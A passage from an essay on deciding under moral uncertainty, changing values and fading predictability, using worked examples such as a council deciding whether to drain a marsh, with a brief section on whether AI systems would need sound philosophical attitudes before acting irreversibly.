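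Even with good records, people have to decide which past cases resemble the present one. Solar radiation management might be compared with major new technologies, whose surprises have often been bad, or with emergency measures against a growing danger. Choosing a secure option can be just as difficult, as Quiggin (2013) shows in *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle*. Continuing to emit greenhouse gases exposes people to changes in the climate that nobody can predict, although it may look like the status quo. Quiggin thought the cost of cutting emissions was much better understood, and estimated that a 90% cut over forty years would cost between 1.8% and 4.2% of national income. He therefore treated stabilising the climate as the secure option, even though it requires large changes to the economy.

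Quiggin also wanted carbon dioxide levels low enough to leave a fallback if the climate proved more sensitive than expected. He suggested injecting particles into the stratosphere as one fallback, and acknowledged the risk of unforeseen side effects. But a fallback is supposed to limit the loss to a known amount, and Steele and Stefánsson treat this measure as a leading example of an act whose effects nobody can list.

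If nobody can tell whether surprises in a class of decisions are mostly good or mostly bad, unawareness gives no reason to refuse, though some philosophers take it as a reason to doubt that anyone can compare the total consequences of two acts. Much weaker evidence is enough to justify investigating first. In the example with both kinds of surprise, if half are bad, studying first is worth 9.5, compared with 6 for approving at once. Studying first remains better as long as more than one surprise in nine is bad, because the chooser can reject the project after bad news and still go ahead after good news.

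## Uncertainty about what is morally right

Even someone who had thought of every possibility and knew all the facts might not know what to do. Suppose a town council can permanently drain a marsh to create farmland. Surveys have established how much food the land would produce and how many birds would die, but the council still can't decide because its members don't know how much the birds matter. This is moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about what is right or valuable, and another survey wouldn't reduce it.

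Suppose the council has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 in the moral theory that only people's welfare counts and 0.3 in the theory that animals' welfare counts too. Draining the marsh is worth +10 on the first theory and −15 on the second. Leaving it alone is worth 0 on both.

Some philosophers think these credences don't affect what the council ought to do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman argues that if people's duties depended on their moral beliefs, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she thinks it doesn't. Brian Weatherson objects that people who act on such credences care about doing the right thing as such, when they should care about the people and the birds. But the council has to do something, and its members can't follow the advice to act on the true theory if they don't know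 which one it is.

### Rules for choosing between theories

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory one thinks most likely. Under this rule, the council drains the marsh. It would do so even if its credence in the people-only theory were 0.51 and the loss on the animal-welfare theory were 1,000, which seems reckless.

The rule also depends on how people count theories. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.08 in each of ten other theories, all of which count against the act that utilitarianism favours. Under the rule, they should follow utilitarianism, although they are 80% sure it gives the wrong answer. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule in 2014, abandoned it in 2022 because people who follow it can make a series of choices that is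 worse in expectation, on every theory they take seriously, than another series open to them.

Another rule takes the stakes into account. The expected choiceworthiness of an act is the average of its values on the rival theories, weighted by credence in each. For draining the marsh, it is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

so the council should go ahead. It should leave the marsh alone if its credence in the animal-welfare theory rises above 0.4. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend maximising expected choiceworthiness whenever people can compare values across the theories.

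A third approach is to imagine a negotiation in which each theory has a representative, whose influence is proportional to the council's credence in that theory. Suppose the two representatives will draw lots if they can't agree, with a 0.7 chance of draining the marsh. The people-only representative then expects 7 and the animal-welfare representative expects −10.5. If half the marsh has most of the good soil and few of the birds, draining only that half might be worth 8 on the people-only theory and −4 on the other, so both representatives would prefer it to the draw. They can agree on this without knowing whether a gain of 8 on one theory is larger than a loss of 4 on the other.

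The result of bargaining depends on what happens if the representatives don't agree. If each had a veto instead, the marsh would stay as it is unless the animal-welfare representative received something in return. Bargaining also works badly for a single all-or-nothing act, because the representatives have nothing to trade.

The choice of rule can make a large difference. Van de Poel imagines a government deciding on a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government takes three moral theories seriously: a utilitarian theory that seeks the greatest overall benefit, a social justice theory that gives special weight to the most vulnerable, and a libertarian theory that seeks to limit restrictions on freedom.

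| | Utilitarian (credence 0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 |

A full lockdown has the highest expected choiceworthiness, 31 compared with 26 for each of the other options, and is also best under the most likely theory. A partial lockdown wins if the government uses only each theory's ranking of the options, whether it awards points for each place or compares the options in pairs. If the government picks the option whose worst score is least bad, it chooses no lockdown. If it picks the option most likely to be permissible, no lockdown and a full lockdown tie on van de Poel's figures.

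Someone unsure which rule to use could give each rule a credence, but would then need a further rule for combining them, and so on without end. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project. Philip Trammell showed in 2021 that, under moderately strong assumptions, the different rules converge on the same ranking at higher levels of the regress.

### What it is worth to learn more about morality

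The council could also wait and think. Its members might hold public hearings, read what philosophers have written about animals, or spend some time at the marsh. Suppose this costs 1, whatever they do afterwards, and settles which theory is right with probability s. If it does, they drain the marsh only if the people-only theory is right, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If it doesn't, they drain it anyway, which is worth 2.5. Waiting is therefore worth

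7s + 2.5(1 − s) − 1 = 1.5 + 4.5s

This is more than 2.5 if s is above about 0.22. The gain is ordinary option value, except that the council may learn something about what is morally right.

A 22% chance may seem easy to reach, but the calculation assumes that the council will know whether it has settled the question. People who change their moral views can rarely check the new ones against anything. Suppose instead that reflection always produces a verdict, which is right with probability q whichever theory is true. If the council drains the marsh only after a favourable verdict, waiting is worth

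0.7q × 10 − 0.3(1 − q) × 15 − 1 = 11.5q − 5.5

Now waiting is better only if q is above about 0.7, so the council needs a good deal of confidence in moral argument.

MacAskill and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a more realistic case. The leader of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Spending it on malaria nets would provide 100,000 years of healthy human life, while spending it on campaigns against caging hens would keep 380 million hens out of cages for a year each. She is 99% sure that keeping hens out of cages has no moral value, but thinks there is a 1% chance that each hen's year out of a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. In that case the campaigns would be worth 3.8 million healthy human years. Their expected value is therefore 38,000 years, less than the nets' 100,000, so she should buy nets.

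Finding out for certain how much the hens matter would give her a 1% chance of gaining another 3.7 million years by switching to the campaigns. That makes the information worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the price of the nets. With a fixed budget, she should be willing to spend up to 27% of it on finding out. That share falls to 18.5% if philosophical argument is right only 90% of the time, and to 2.9% if it is right 75% of the time. At 70%, she should spend nothing, because she would buy nets whatever the philosophers concluded.

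These amounts are the most she should pay, and a few months' reading might cost far less. MacAskill and colleagues note that foundations rarely spend anything on such questions. They suggest that people estimate what they would learn by considering how often ethical study has changed their views and how much it has improved their decisions.

Someone who follows My Favourite Theory has no such reason to investigate. They judge only by the people-only theory, under which draining the marsh now is worth 10, and a year of reflection can only reduce that value and risk persuading them not to drain it. The case for moral learning therefore depends on giving some weight to theories one thinks are probably false.

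### Comparing values across theories

These calculations treat +10 on one theory and −15 on another as measured in the same unit. If every figure on the animal-welfare theory were a tenth as large, draining the marsh would have an expected value of 6.55. Reflection could then add at most 0.45, which is less than the value lost by waiting. The cases for waiting and for acting therefore depend equally on how the two theories' values are compared.

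It is hard to say what would make one comparison of stakes across moral views correct. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who believes that killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting die, but who also takes seriously the view that they are equally bad. On that second view, letting die might be as bad as she now thinks killing is, or killing might be only as bad as she now thinks letting die is. Both versions rank acts the same way, but their stakes differ by a factor of 1,000.

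Sometimes the theories have enough in common to share a unit of value. Both of the council's theories count people's welfare, so it is natural to assume that a meal for a hungry family is worth the same on each, and to measure the birds against that meal. This doesn't help much with theories that have little in common, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that all theories place acts on a single scale of choiceworthiness. Van de Poel replies that even if such a scale exists, a government can't learn from it which numbers to put in the table.

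Another method is to put the theories on a common scale before weighting them by credence. Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 treating the gap between the best and worst available options as the same size on every theory. With only two options, this always favours the one that is more likely to be right. The council would drain the marsh whether the loss on the animal-welfare theory was 15 or 15,000, so the method removes the reason for caution that the stakes provided. A later version equalises the spread of values across all possible acts, not just those available, but nobody has found a clearly correct way to count all possible acts.

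Van de Poel also objects that, even if people can make the comparisons, governments owe reasons to those they put at risk. A government can defend a full lockdown by explaining that it protects the people most likely to die. It can't justify the lockdown well to a bankrupt shopkeeper by saying only that 31 is more than 26, because those numbers mix moral reasons with the government's confidence in them. Defenders of the rule could answer that it is more likely to lead to the right decision, and that people accept election results without agreeing with the reasons behind every vote. Van de Poel replies that elections have a democratic legitimacy that one official's credences lack.

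Van de Poel would rather treat moral theories as sources of reasons that may all be relevant, and have people deliberate until their principles and judgements fit together. On this approach, moral uncertainty is a reason to take extra precautions, look for new options, and make decisions that people can adjust later. Decision-makers could imagine judging each possible outcome in hindsight by different theories, and avoid any outcome that would be unacceptable under a credible theory.

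This supports caution about irreversible acts without requiring any calculation, but it doesn't resolve the hardest cases. If the council can't feed the town without draining the marsh, either choice will be wrong according to some credible theory. Van de Poel accepts that people may then have to look for the least unacceptable outcome, which brings back the problem of comparing theories.

### Small credences and enormous stakes

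When people weigh moral theories by their stakes, a theory they hardly believe can decide the outcome. Suppose the council has a credence of 0.001 in a theory on which the marsh is sacred and draining it is worth −10,000. This lowers the expected choiceworthiness of draining it by about 10, far more than the 2.5 in its favour. If the loss is infinite, as it might be on a theory that forbids an act absolutely, any credence above zero is enough to decide against the act.

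This argument against irreversible acts works just as well against leaving things alone, since there could be a theory on which people have an absolute duty to cultivate the land. MacAskill and colleagues think people should give at least a little credence to theories on which an option is infinitely wrong and to others on which it is infinitely right. The option's expected choiceworthiness is then undefined, and the rule gives no recommendation. They don't claim to have a full solution, but they point out that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, because there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect the best solution to be the same in both cases.

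The usual remedies have their own drawbacks. If people ignore credences below some threshold, the threshold is arbitrary, and many small risks ignored one at a time can add up to a large one. If they cap how much value there can be, they face the same objection as the view that each further unit of goodness counts for less. Bargaining does better because a representative with a thousandth of the influence can't dictate the result, however much is at stake on their theory, as long as no representative has a veto.

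### Whether leaving things alone is morally safe

Leaving the marsh alone scores 0 on both theories, which makes it look like the safe choice. In the seventeenth century, Jansenist theologians held that people should play safe in this way and avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive, and some thought an act was allowed if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the one forbidding it.

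The Jansenist rule works only if some option is certainly permissible, and such options are rarer than they seem. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the argument that someone who is unsure whether abortion is gravely wrong should have the child, because that is certainly permissible. They reply that raising a child takes money that could prevent deaths from extreme poverty. If letting people die is as bad as killing them, having the child carries a serious moral risk too. They take no position on abortion itself, and argue only that moral uncertainty alone doesn't settle the question.

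Rules that aim at safety also depend on where zero falls on each theory's scale. Suppose people in the town are already hungry, so that on the people-only theory leaving the marsh alone is worth −20 and draining it is worth −10. Draining is still better by 10 on that theory, so its advantage in expected choiceworthiness is still 2.5. But suppose the council chooses the option whose worst score is least bad. It would have left the marsh alone with the original figures, because 0 is better than −15, but it would drain the marsh with the new ones, because −15 is better than −20.

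How much is lost by taking time to reflect also depends on which moral theory is right. On the people-only theory, a year's delay means a year without the extra food, while on the animal-welfare theory it gives the birds another year of life. A council that counts the delay as a loss of 1 under either theory has already made a judgement about whose losses count.

### Improvement, drift and under-defined values

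Waiting to reflect makes sense only if people's views are likely to improve. MacAskill and colleagues think that studying moral philosophy can improve them by exposing people to arguments they wouldn't otherwise have heard. As a sign that study makes a difference, they note that philosophers are more likely than other people to think it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat. This is fairly weak evidence, because people who become philosophers may have been different to begin with, and a change of view isn't necessarily an improvement. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people probably give too much weight to new moral arguments, but they also think self-interest and conformity lead people to resist changes they ought to make.

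In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor describes how reflection could go wrong even in ideal conditions. He imagines a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser, where people can run experiments on simulated copies of themselves. Their conclusions might still depend on the order in which they met the arguments or on the adviser's wording. Someone who reflected alone for years might become lonely, while someone who brought friends might absorb their values. With the outside world paused, people might also lose the urgency that had made them care about poverty or factory farming. Some might find the experience so strange that they settled on an answer just to be finished.

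Gloor questions whether there is always a correct moral answer to find. A person's idealised values are those they would hold if they were perfectly wise and informed. If small differences in how the person reflected would lead to very different values, their idealised values are under-defined, and no single answer is correct. Gloor thinks there are probably no moral truths that hold whatever anyone values, so nothing else could settle the matter. He also thinks people can't avoid the problem by keeping an open mind, because deciding how to reflect already requires many of the judgements they hoped to postpone. In his view, there is no single right time to stop reflecting and form convictions.

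Suppose that 70% of the ways the council's members might reflect would lead them to the people-only theory and the rest to the animal-welfare theory. If they would be happy to act on whichever conclusion they reached, the original calculation still holds, with s as the chance that they reach one. If they would regard the conclusion as an accident of which book they read first, a year of reflection would delay the decision and be no better than tossing a coin, so they might as well decide now. But they may need to reflect for a while to find out which view they would take. Gloor says that values can be more or less under-defined, so people could also find that reflection settles some questions and not others.

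### The long reflection

Toby Ord proposes that humanity as a whole take time for moral learning. In *The Precipice* (2020), he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at one in six over the next hundred years. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks humanity should first make itself safe from such risks. It could then enter a "Long Reflection", a period in which people work out what the best kind of future would be.

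William MacAskill has imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settles other stars. If humanity lasts for a billion years, that is a hundred-thousandth of its future. He supports the idea by pointing to past mistakes. Aristotle, for example, was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet he defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of the proposal, adds that biology and scarce resources limit what people can do today. Later generations may have far more power to make lasting changes, and so more to lose by acting on a moral mistake.

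*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that humanity couldn't reach a long reflection without first making the choices it is meant to examine. For example, people might need a world government to remove the danger of nuclear war. MacAskill, whom the essay quotes at length, also suggests that participants might have enhanced their own intelligence, but whether to alter human nature is one of the main questions they would be meant to consider.

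According to the essay, the pause is also unlikely to last. Some 500 generations would have to give up benefits for the sake of people in the distant future. Any group that expected others to break the agreement would have a reason to break it first, and preventing this might take an authoritarian government. Even if the chance of the pause ending were only one in a thousand each year, it would almost certainly end within 10,000 years. The same problem applies to any irreversible step that people must keep refusing to take. Powerful computers might shorten the reflection to a few days, but people would still have to build them safely first.

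The essay's last objection is that there may be no single answer to find. Classical and Christian ideals are both attractive, and nobody has reconciled them in two thousand years. Philosophers in the long reflection would also belong to a particular society and might defend whatever it depended on, as Aristotle did.

These objections are strong against a single pause that begins only when humanity is safe and ends with complete agreement, but weaker against the underlying advice. People who need some irreversible changes to survive can still leave other questions open, and they can rule out some bad futures without agreeing on the best one. For example, a world government with a fixed term would settle less than a permanent one.

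### Asking AI systems to become wiser first

Some people hope that advanced AI systems could do much of this thinking, and would tell the systems to become wiser before doing anything irreversible in unfamiliar areas. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that these systems would still need suitable starting attitudes. Whether a decision counts as a catastrophic mistake depends partly on what makes a belief reasonable, a choice rational and a philosophical argument good, and no experiment can show which views on these questions are correct.

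Engineers can test whether a system writes working code or makes accurate forecasts. But a system could pass all such tests, and have no goal of taking power from people, without sharing the philosophical attitudes that people would endorse after careful thought. If early systems have poor attitudes, they may pass them on to later ones. DiGiovanni considers it an open question how likely this is, and recommends that people think in advance about questions where an early error would be hard to correct, even if they can't answer them fully.

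A promise to defer to a wiser version of oneself can also go wrong. Suppose a system commits to doing whatever such a version would have wanted, and defines "wiser" using its present method of assigning probabilities. If it later decides that this method was mistaken, the commitment still binds it to that method. Asking copies of itself to think further may not help, because they start with the same attitudes. It could try to work out what its developers would have concluded under ideal conditions, but it would need a view about which conditions are ideal.

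## Values that change over time

People's values change through careful reflection, but also through age, work, friends and habit, often without anyone deciding that they should. Someone who acts irreversibly on their current values may have to live with the result after those values have changed.

### How well people foresee their own changes

Young adults pay to remove tattoos they paid for as teenagers. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, suggested that people make such choices because they underestimate how much they will change. Nearly all of the more than 19,000 people in their studies, aged 18 to 68, joined through the website of a French television programme. Some predicted how they would fill in a questionnaire in ten years, and others filled it in as they would have ten years earlier. The psychologists compared the predictions of people at each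 age with the memories of people ten years older.

At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The regression coefficient for predicting rather than remembering was −0.14 for personality, −0.19 for preferences such as favourite food, and −0.46 for values such as security and success, where zero would mean no difference. In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a concert this week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

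Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the evidence relied on memory instead of following the same people over time. Quoidbach and colleagues had made one such check, though it covered personality and not values. They used an American survey that measured 3,808 people twice, about a decade apart. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.52, almost the same as the 0.51 between present and remembered personality. The correlation between present and predicted personality was higher, at 0.65, which means people predicted less change.

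Another objection, which Berreby attributes to the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, is that people can expect to change without knowing how. If each of someone's five favourite things has a 30% chance of changing, the best guess about each is that it will stay the same, yet there is an 83% chance that at least one will change. This doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared when the psychologists asked 1,163 people how much they would change "as a person".

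Later researchers did follow the same people over time. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, studied 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, the students predicted 0.72 standard deviations less change than occurred, and the changes they missed were mostly for the worse. In the year-long study, students whose personality ratings fell had predicted an average rise of 4 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings dropped by 12. Those whose ratings rose had predicted a rise of 8 points, and the actual rise was 13.

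Part of this gap may be measurement error. Two ratings made months apart will differ somewhat even if nothing has changed, but people make their predictions in the same sitting as they rate themselves. A ten-item personality questionnaire was the only measure that didn't fit the pattern, and it was the more reliable of the two personality measures.

The illusion may also describe the average better than it describes most individuals. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) found that only 36% of 2,390 Americans had underestimated how much their life satisfaction would change over nine years. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) replied that the average change was still larger than people had predicted. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020)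 confirmed that, ignoring the direction of change, the average was 0.97 points on an eleven-point scale, compared with a predicted 0.82.

Whatever people expect, their values keep changing in adulthood. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German surveys that had followed people for 18 and 26 years, and found that values kept changing until about the age of 40. People came to care more about others' welfare, security and tradition, and less about success and power. Some of this change is therefore predictable, and a 25-year-old could allow for it.

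### Changes in a society's values

A society's values can change more than one person's usually do. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, gives the example of birth outside marriage, which was a serious moral matter in England until the early twentieth century and arguably has no moral significance there today. Chastity has lost much of its importance in Western countries since the 1960s. New values also appear, such as sustainability, which became widely accepted only in the last decades of the twentieth century.

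Hopster thinks people can identify realistic changes in values, even though no one can predict them. A change is realistic if it fits what people know and has some positive support, such as a historical precedent or a plausible cause. A world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees is possible in some sense, but nothing suggests that it will come about. Since probabilities are so uncertain, Hopster recommends concentrating on realistic changes that carry serious moral risks. For the council deciding whether to drain a marsh, one such change is a continued rise in the moral status of animals.

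This method can miss new values, such as sustainability in its day. It can also favour inaction if people look only for changes that would make an act seem worse. Later generations might instead condemn the council for leaving people hungry.

### Why new values are harder to judge than new facts

When people act differently because they learned a fact, they can still judge the change by their earlier values. Someone who stops eating at a restaurant after hearing that it poisons its customers is doing what they would have wanted all along, had they known. Changes in what people value for its own sake are different. Suppose a painter cares most about art when she is young and most about her family at fifty. At fifty, she may know nothing that would persuade her younger self. Each self ranks the two ways of life by her own values and thinks the other is wrong.

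*The Desire Machine* explains why neither earlier nor later values can serve as the standard for judging a change in values. If people judge a change by their earlier desires, almost every change is a loss, because someone who stops wanting a thing is less likely to bring it about. Adults would then have been wrong to give up the ambitions they had at five. But if people judge a change by their later desires, the best desires to acquire are the easiest to satisfy. The paper describes a machine that makes people want whatever actually happens. Its users would be completely satisfied, approve of every injustice and have no reason to do anything.

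Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, argues that people should make choices based on the preferences they have at the time. Someone may now want to spend all their money on films, but expect that at fifty they will wish they had bought a house. They can't follow both preferences, because that would mean ranking films above a house and a house above films. Macintosh also asks why they should care now about getting something they don't yet want.

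### Choices that change the person choosing

Some acts themselves change people's values. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and changes what they care about most. One of her examples is becoming a parent. People can't know beforehand what having their own child will be like, and the values they would use to judge it may change once the child arrives. According to a summary by Oxford University Press (2021), Paul concludes that, on common assumptions about rational choice, people may have no satisfactory reasons for choosing either way. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

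Someone deciding whether to have children could also ask parents whether they are glad they did, though parents will answer with the values that parenthood has given them. Their answers are useful for judging whether one would be happy as a parent, but less useful for deciding whether one should want to become a person with those values.

In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit (1985) had already described big decisions of this kind. They abruptly change a person's beliefs and values and can't be undone, and the person knows this when deciding. One of her examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry. She added that going back may be meaningless as well as difficult, because even when people can return to their old circumstances, they can't simply decide to be who they were.

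This reveals another weakness in measuring reversibility by the cost of returning. Suppose a student joins a strict religious community that anyone may leave for the price of a bus ticket. By that measure, joining is almost completely reversible. But if living there gives her the community's values, she will never want to buy the ticket, so being able to leave protects her only from mistakes she would still see as mistakes.

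Richard Pettigrew proposes that people weigh the values of their past, present and future selves, much as a group might weigh the wishes of its members. Suppose a doctor is thinking of becoming a monk. His past self gave up a great deal to study medicine. His future self would come to love whichever life he chose, but would love monastic life more.

| | Past self (weight 0.2) | Present self (0.4) | Future self (0.4) |
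|---|---|---|---|
| Remain a doctor | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Become a monk | 0 | 5 | 12 |

The weighted averages are 7.2 for remaining a doctor and 6.8 for becoming a monk, so he should remain a doctor. Averaging answers Macintosh's worry about contradictory rankings because it gives a single ranking, but it doesn't settle how much weight each self should have. If the weights were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the averages would be 8 for becoming a monk and 6.8 for remaining a doctor.

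A more serious difficulty is that the 12 comes from a person the choice would create. If the monastery gave its novices a drug that made them adore the place, the 12 might rise to 20, and the case for entering would look stronger. The doctor could give less weight to a future self produced by a drug, but he would then need a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

### Why uncertain tastes make a larger menu worth more

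Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. A person who doesn't know what they will want may value having both of two options more than having either alone. Kreps showed that people with preferences of this kind act as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. In a simple version with probabilities, a menu is worth

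Σ p(s) × max u(x, s)

where p(s) is the probability of having taste s, and u(x, s) is how good item x is for someone with that taste. The sum runs over the possible tastes, and the maximum is over the items on the menu.

Suppose a woman owns a city flat and a seaside cottage but can live in only one. She prefers the city now, but there is a 30% chance that in ten years she will prefer the sea.

| | Prefers the city (0.7) | Prefers the sea (0.3) |
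|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 | 2 |
| Cottage | 4 | 12 |

If she sells the cottage for good, her prospects are worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If she keeps both, they are worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 3 to keep the cottage.

The calculation is the same as for waiting to learn about a forest, except that she is learning about her own taste. If she underestimated the chance of coming to prefer the sea and put it at only 10%, she would value keeping the cottage at 1 and might sell it too cheaply. The economists Ahn and Sarver study a related model, in which people completely overlook some of the tastes they turn out to have.

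The example assumes that satisfying her later taste counts as a gain now. This seems right for homes but may not be for moral values. Suppose a vegetarian is stocking a freezer, and there is a 30% chance she will later lose her concern for animals. She values a vegetarian meal at 10 and a meal with meat at −20, and she judges her later meals by the values she has today. If the freezer contains only vegetarian food, it is worth 10. If it also contains meat, it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so she prefers the freezer without meat. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's approach to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves in this way.

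### Binding oneself against one's later values

Unstable values can be a reason to act irreversibly. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to go to them, which would be fatal. He has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders until they are out of danger, so that he can hear the song and still sail home.

Derek Parfit described a harder case in 1984. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates, and his socialist ideals require him to give the land to the peasants. He knows that these ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. He thinks his ideals are essential to who he is, and that if he loses them, the man who asks her will no longer be him.

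Keeping his options open would be a poor way for the nobleman to do what he thinks right, because he expects wealth and comfort to make him selfish, and every year of waiting gives them more time to do so. He also doesn't expect to learn anything that would improve the decision. If he does become selfish, the peasants lose their land because he was cautious.

Ulysses has a much stronger case than the nobleman because the song changes him only briefly. Before and after it, he agrees that the sailors should ignore what he says during it. The nobleman may spend the last forty years of his life wishing he had never signed. The nobleman's argument also relies on great confidence in his present ideals. Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people may resist the idea of changing partly because they think their present values are admirable, and someone who thinks this way will tend to see any change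 as a decline.

The evidence on how people foresee change supports both keeping options open and making binding commitments. If people underestimate how much they will change, they keep too few options open. But if they especially overlook changes for the worse, as Molouki and colleagues found, they may also do too little to bind themselves.

### Telling correction from corruption

The nobleman should guard against his values being corrupted but leave room to correct them. One way to tell correction from corruption is to look at how the change came about. Macintosh distinguishes between preferences that develop rationally out of a person's earlier ones and those that result from brainwashing or trauma. Suppose the nobleman's wife asks him at fifty why he wants the land back. If he says that peasants on nearby estates soon lost their new land to moneylenders, he has learned something his younger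 self would have wanted to know. If he says he has grown used to having servants, his younger self would call the change corruption.

Many changes fall between these. He might say that after raising children, he thinks he owes more to them than to strangers. That could be moral insight gained from experience or self-interest he has learned to describe well. His wife can't tell which by looking at how the change happened, because the same years of family life could have produced either.

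Another test is whether the new values fit together better than the old ones. *The Desire Machine* objects that this is too easy to pass, since a tyrant's wish to exile his enemies may fit perfectly with everything else he wants. The test is also too strict, because an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's, although the change is a good one. The paper proposes instead that a desire is fitting only if its object is really desirable. This explains what is wrong with wanting every injustice that happens. But to apply it, the nobleman and his wife would have to agree on what is desirable, and his younger and older selves disagree about that.

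People who can't tell in advance whether a change will be correction or corruption can still choose how tightly to bind themselves. Suppose someone's values will change, and the change has a probability c of being a correction. Acting freely on the new values then gains 10 if they are a correction and loses 10 if they are a corruption. A complete commitment to the old values is worth 0 in either case. A partial safeguard, such as a year's delay and the consent of a friend, lets through 80% of corrections but only 20% of corruptions. It is worth

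0.8c × 10 − 0.2(1 − c) × 10 = 10c − 2

Full freedom is worth 20c − 10. If c is one half, freedom and complete commitment are both worth 0, and the safeguard is worth 3. The safeguard is best whenever c is between 0.2 and 0.8, so people don't need a precise estimate of c, but the safeguard has to stop more corruptions than corrections. If the friend's consent were no better than a coin toss, it would add nothing when c is one half.

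By this reasoning, the nobleman should have let his wife release him only for certain reasons. He might have told her to consent if the gift would harm the peasants, but not if he merely missed the income.

### One person's choice and one generation's choice

The doctor who is thinking of becoming a monk has some protection against a hasty choice, because Catholic orders require a period as a novice and several years under temporary vows before permanent ones. This works like a small trial that shows him what monastic life is like. But it also begins to give him a monk's values, which affect how he judges the trial. He could reduce this problem by spending some time away before taking permanent vows and by talking to friends who knew him earlier.

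He may still reasonably take the vows. They mostly affect him, his later self will remember why he chose them, and people generally accept that adults may make lasting commitments about their own lives. Serious promises would be impossible if people could not bind their later selves. The chance that his values will change is therefore a reason to take his time, but only a weak reason never to take the vows.

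A generation that drains the last marsh in the country is deciding mainly for other people. Ullmann-Margalit left such decisions, like a statesman's decision to go to war, out of her account of opting. The people who will live without the marsh never agreed to lose it, and they can't treat the decision as a promise of their own. Their values will also differ from one another. One person may never come to want the cottage by the sea, but among millions of people over several centuries, some will almost certainly care about marshes. Kreps's reason for keeping a larger menu is therefore stronger for a generation than for one person, though it still has to outweigh what people lose by leaving the land undrained.

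People who grow up without marshes may not miss them, just as people who leave the desire machine approve of whatever happens. Their contentment would be poor evidence that draining the marsh was right, because the draining helped produce it. The doctor's friends can remind him of what he used to care about, but after a few generations there may be nobody who remembers the marsh.

The case for binding is also weaker across generations, because the nobleman gives away land that will be his own, while a generation that makes its values permanent takes decisions away from other people. That generation may still have good reason to fear that its successors' values will be worse, but it can often guard against this without deciding for them. For example, a law might allow the marsh to be drained only after two votes held ten years apart, so that a brief change in values wouldn't be enough to destroy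 it.

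## How fast the power to predict consequences fades

A council deciding whether to drain a marsh can predict next year's harvest fairly well. It can predict much less well how the new farmland will affect where people live in fifty years, and it can barely predict the effect on the district's politics in three hundred. If nobody can restore the marsh, the decision will keep having effects long after the council's forecasts have become useless.

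Two processes limit how far ahead people can predict the results of their actions. Small errors in a forecast can grow until the forecast is worthless, and later events can cancel the predicted effect.

### Growing errors and fading effects

Weather forecasters know the first process well. If a forecast starts with an error e₀, and errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, the error after t years is

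e(t) = e₀ · exp(λt)

Suppose errors double every two years, which makes λ about 0.35 per year. A forecaster who starts with an error of 1%, and can use the forecast until the error reaches 50%, can predict about 11 years ahead. If she measures the present ten times as accurately, starting with an error of 0.1%, she gains only ln(10)/λ, or about 6.6 years. Another tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 years. To predict a century ahead, she would need a starting error more than 20 trillion times smaller than 1%.

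In the second process, later events cancel an action's effects, as when a new government repeals a law. If an effect has a 1% chance of being cancelled each year, the expected share remaining after t years is 0.99 to the power t, which is 37% after 100 years and 0.7% after 500. An effect worth 1 a year is then worth about 100 in total on average, even if the future lasts forever.

If the effects of an action wash out over time, people can more or less ignore the distant future, because they make hardly any difference to it. But if errors in prediction grow, people may change the distant future enormously in ways they can't predict.

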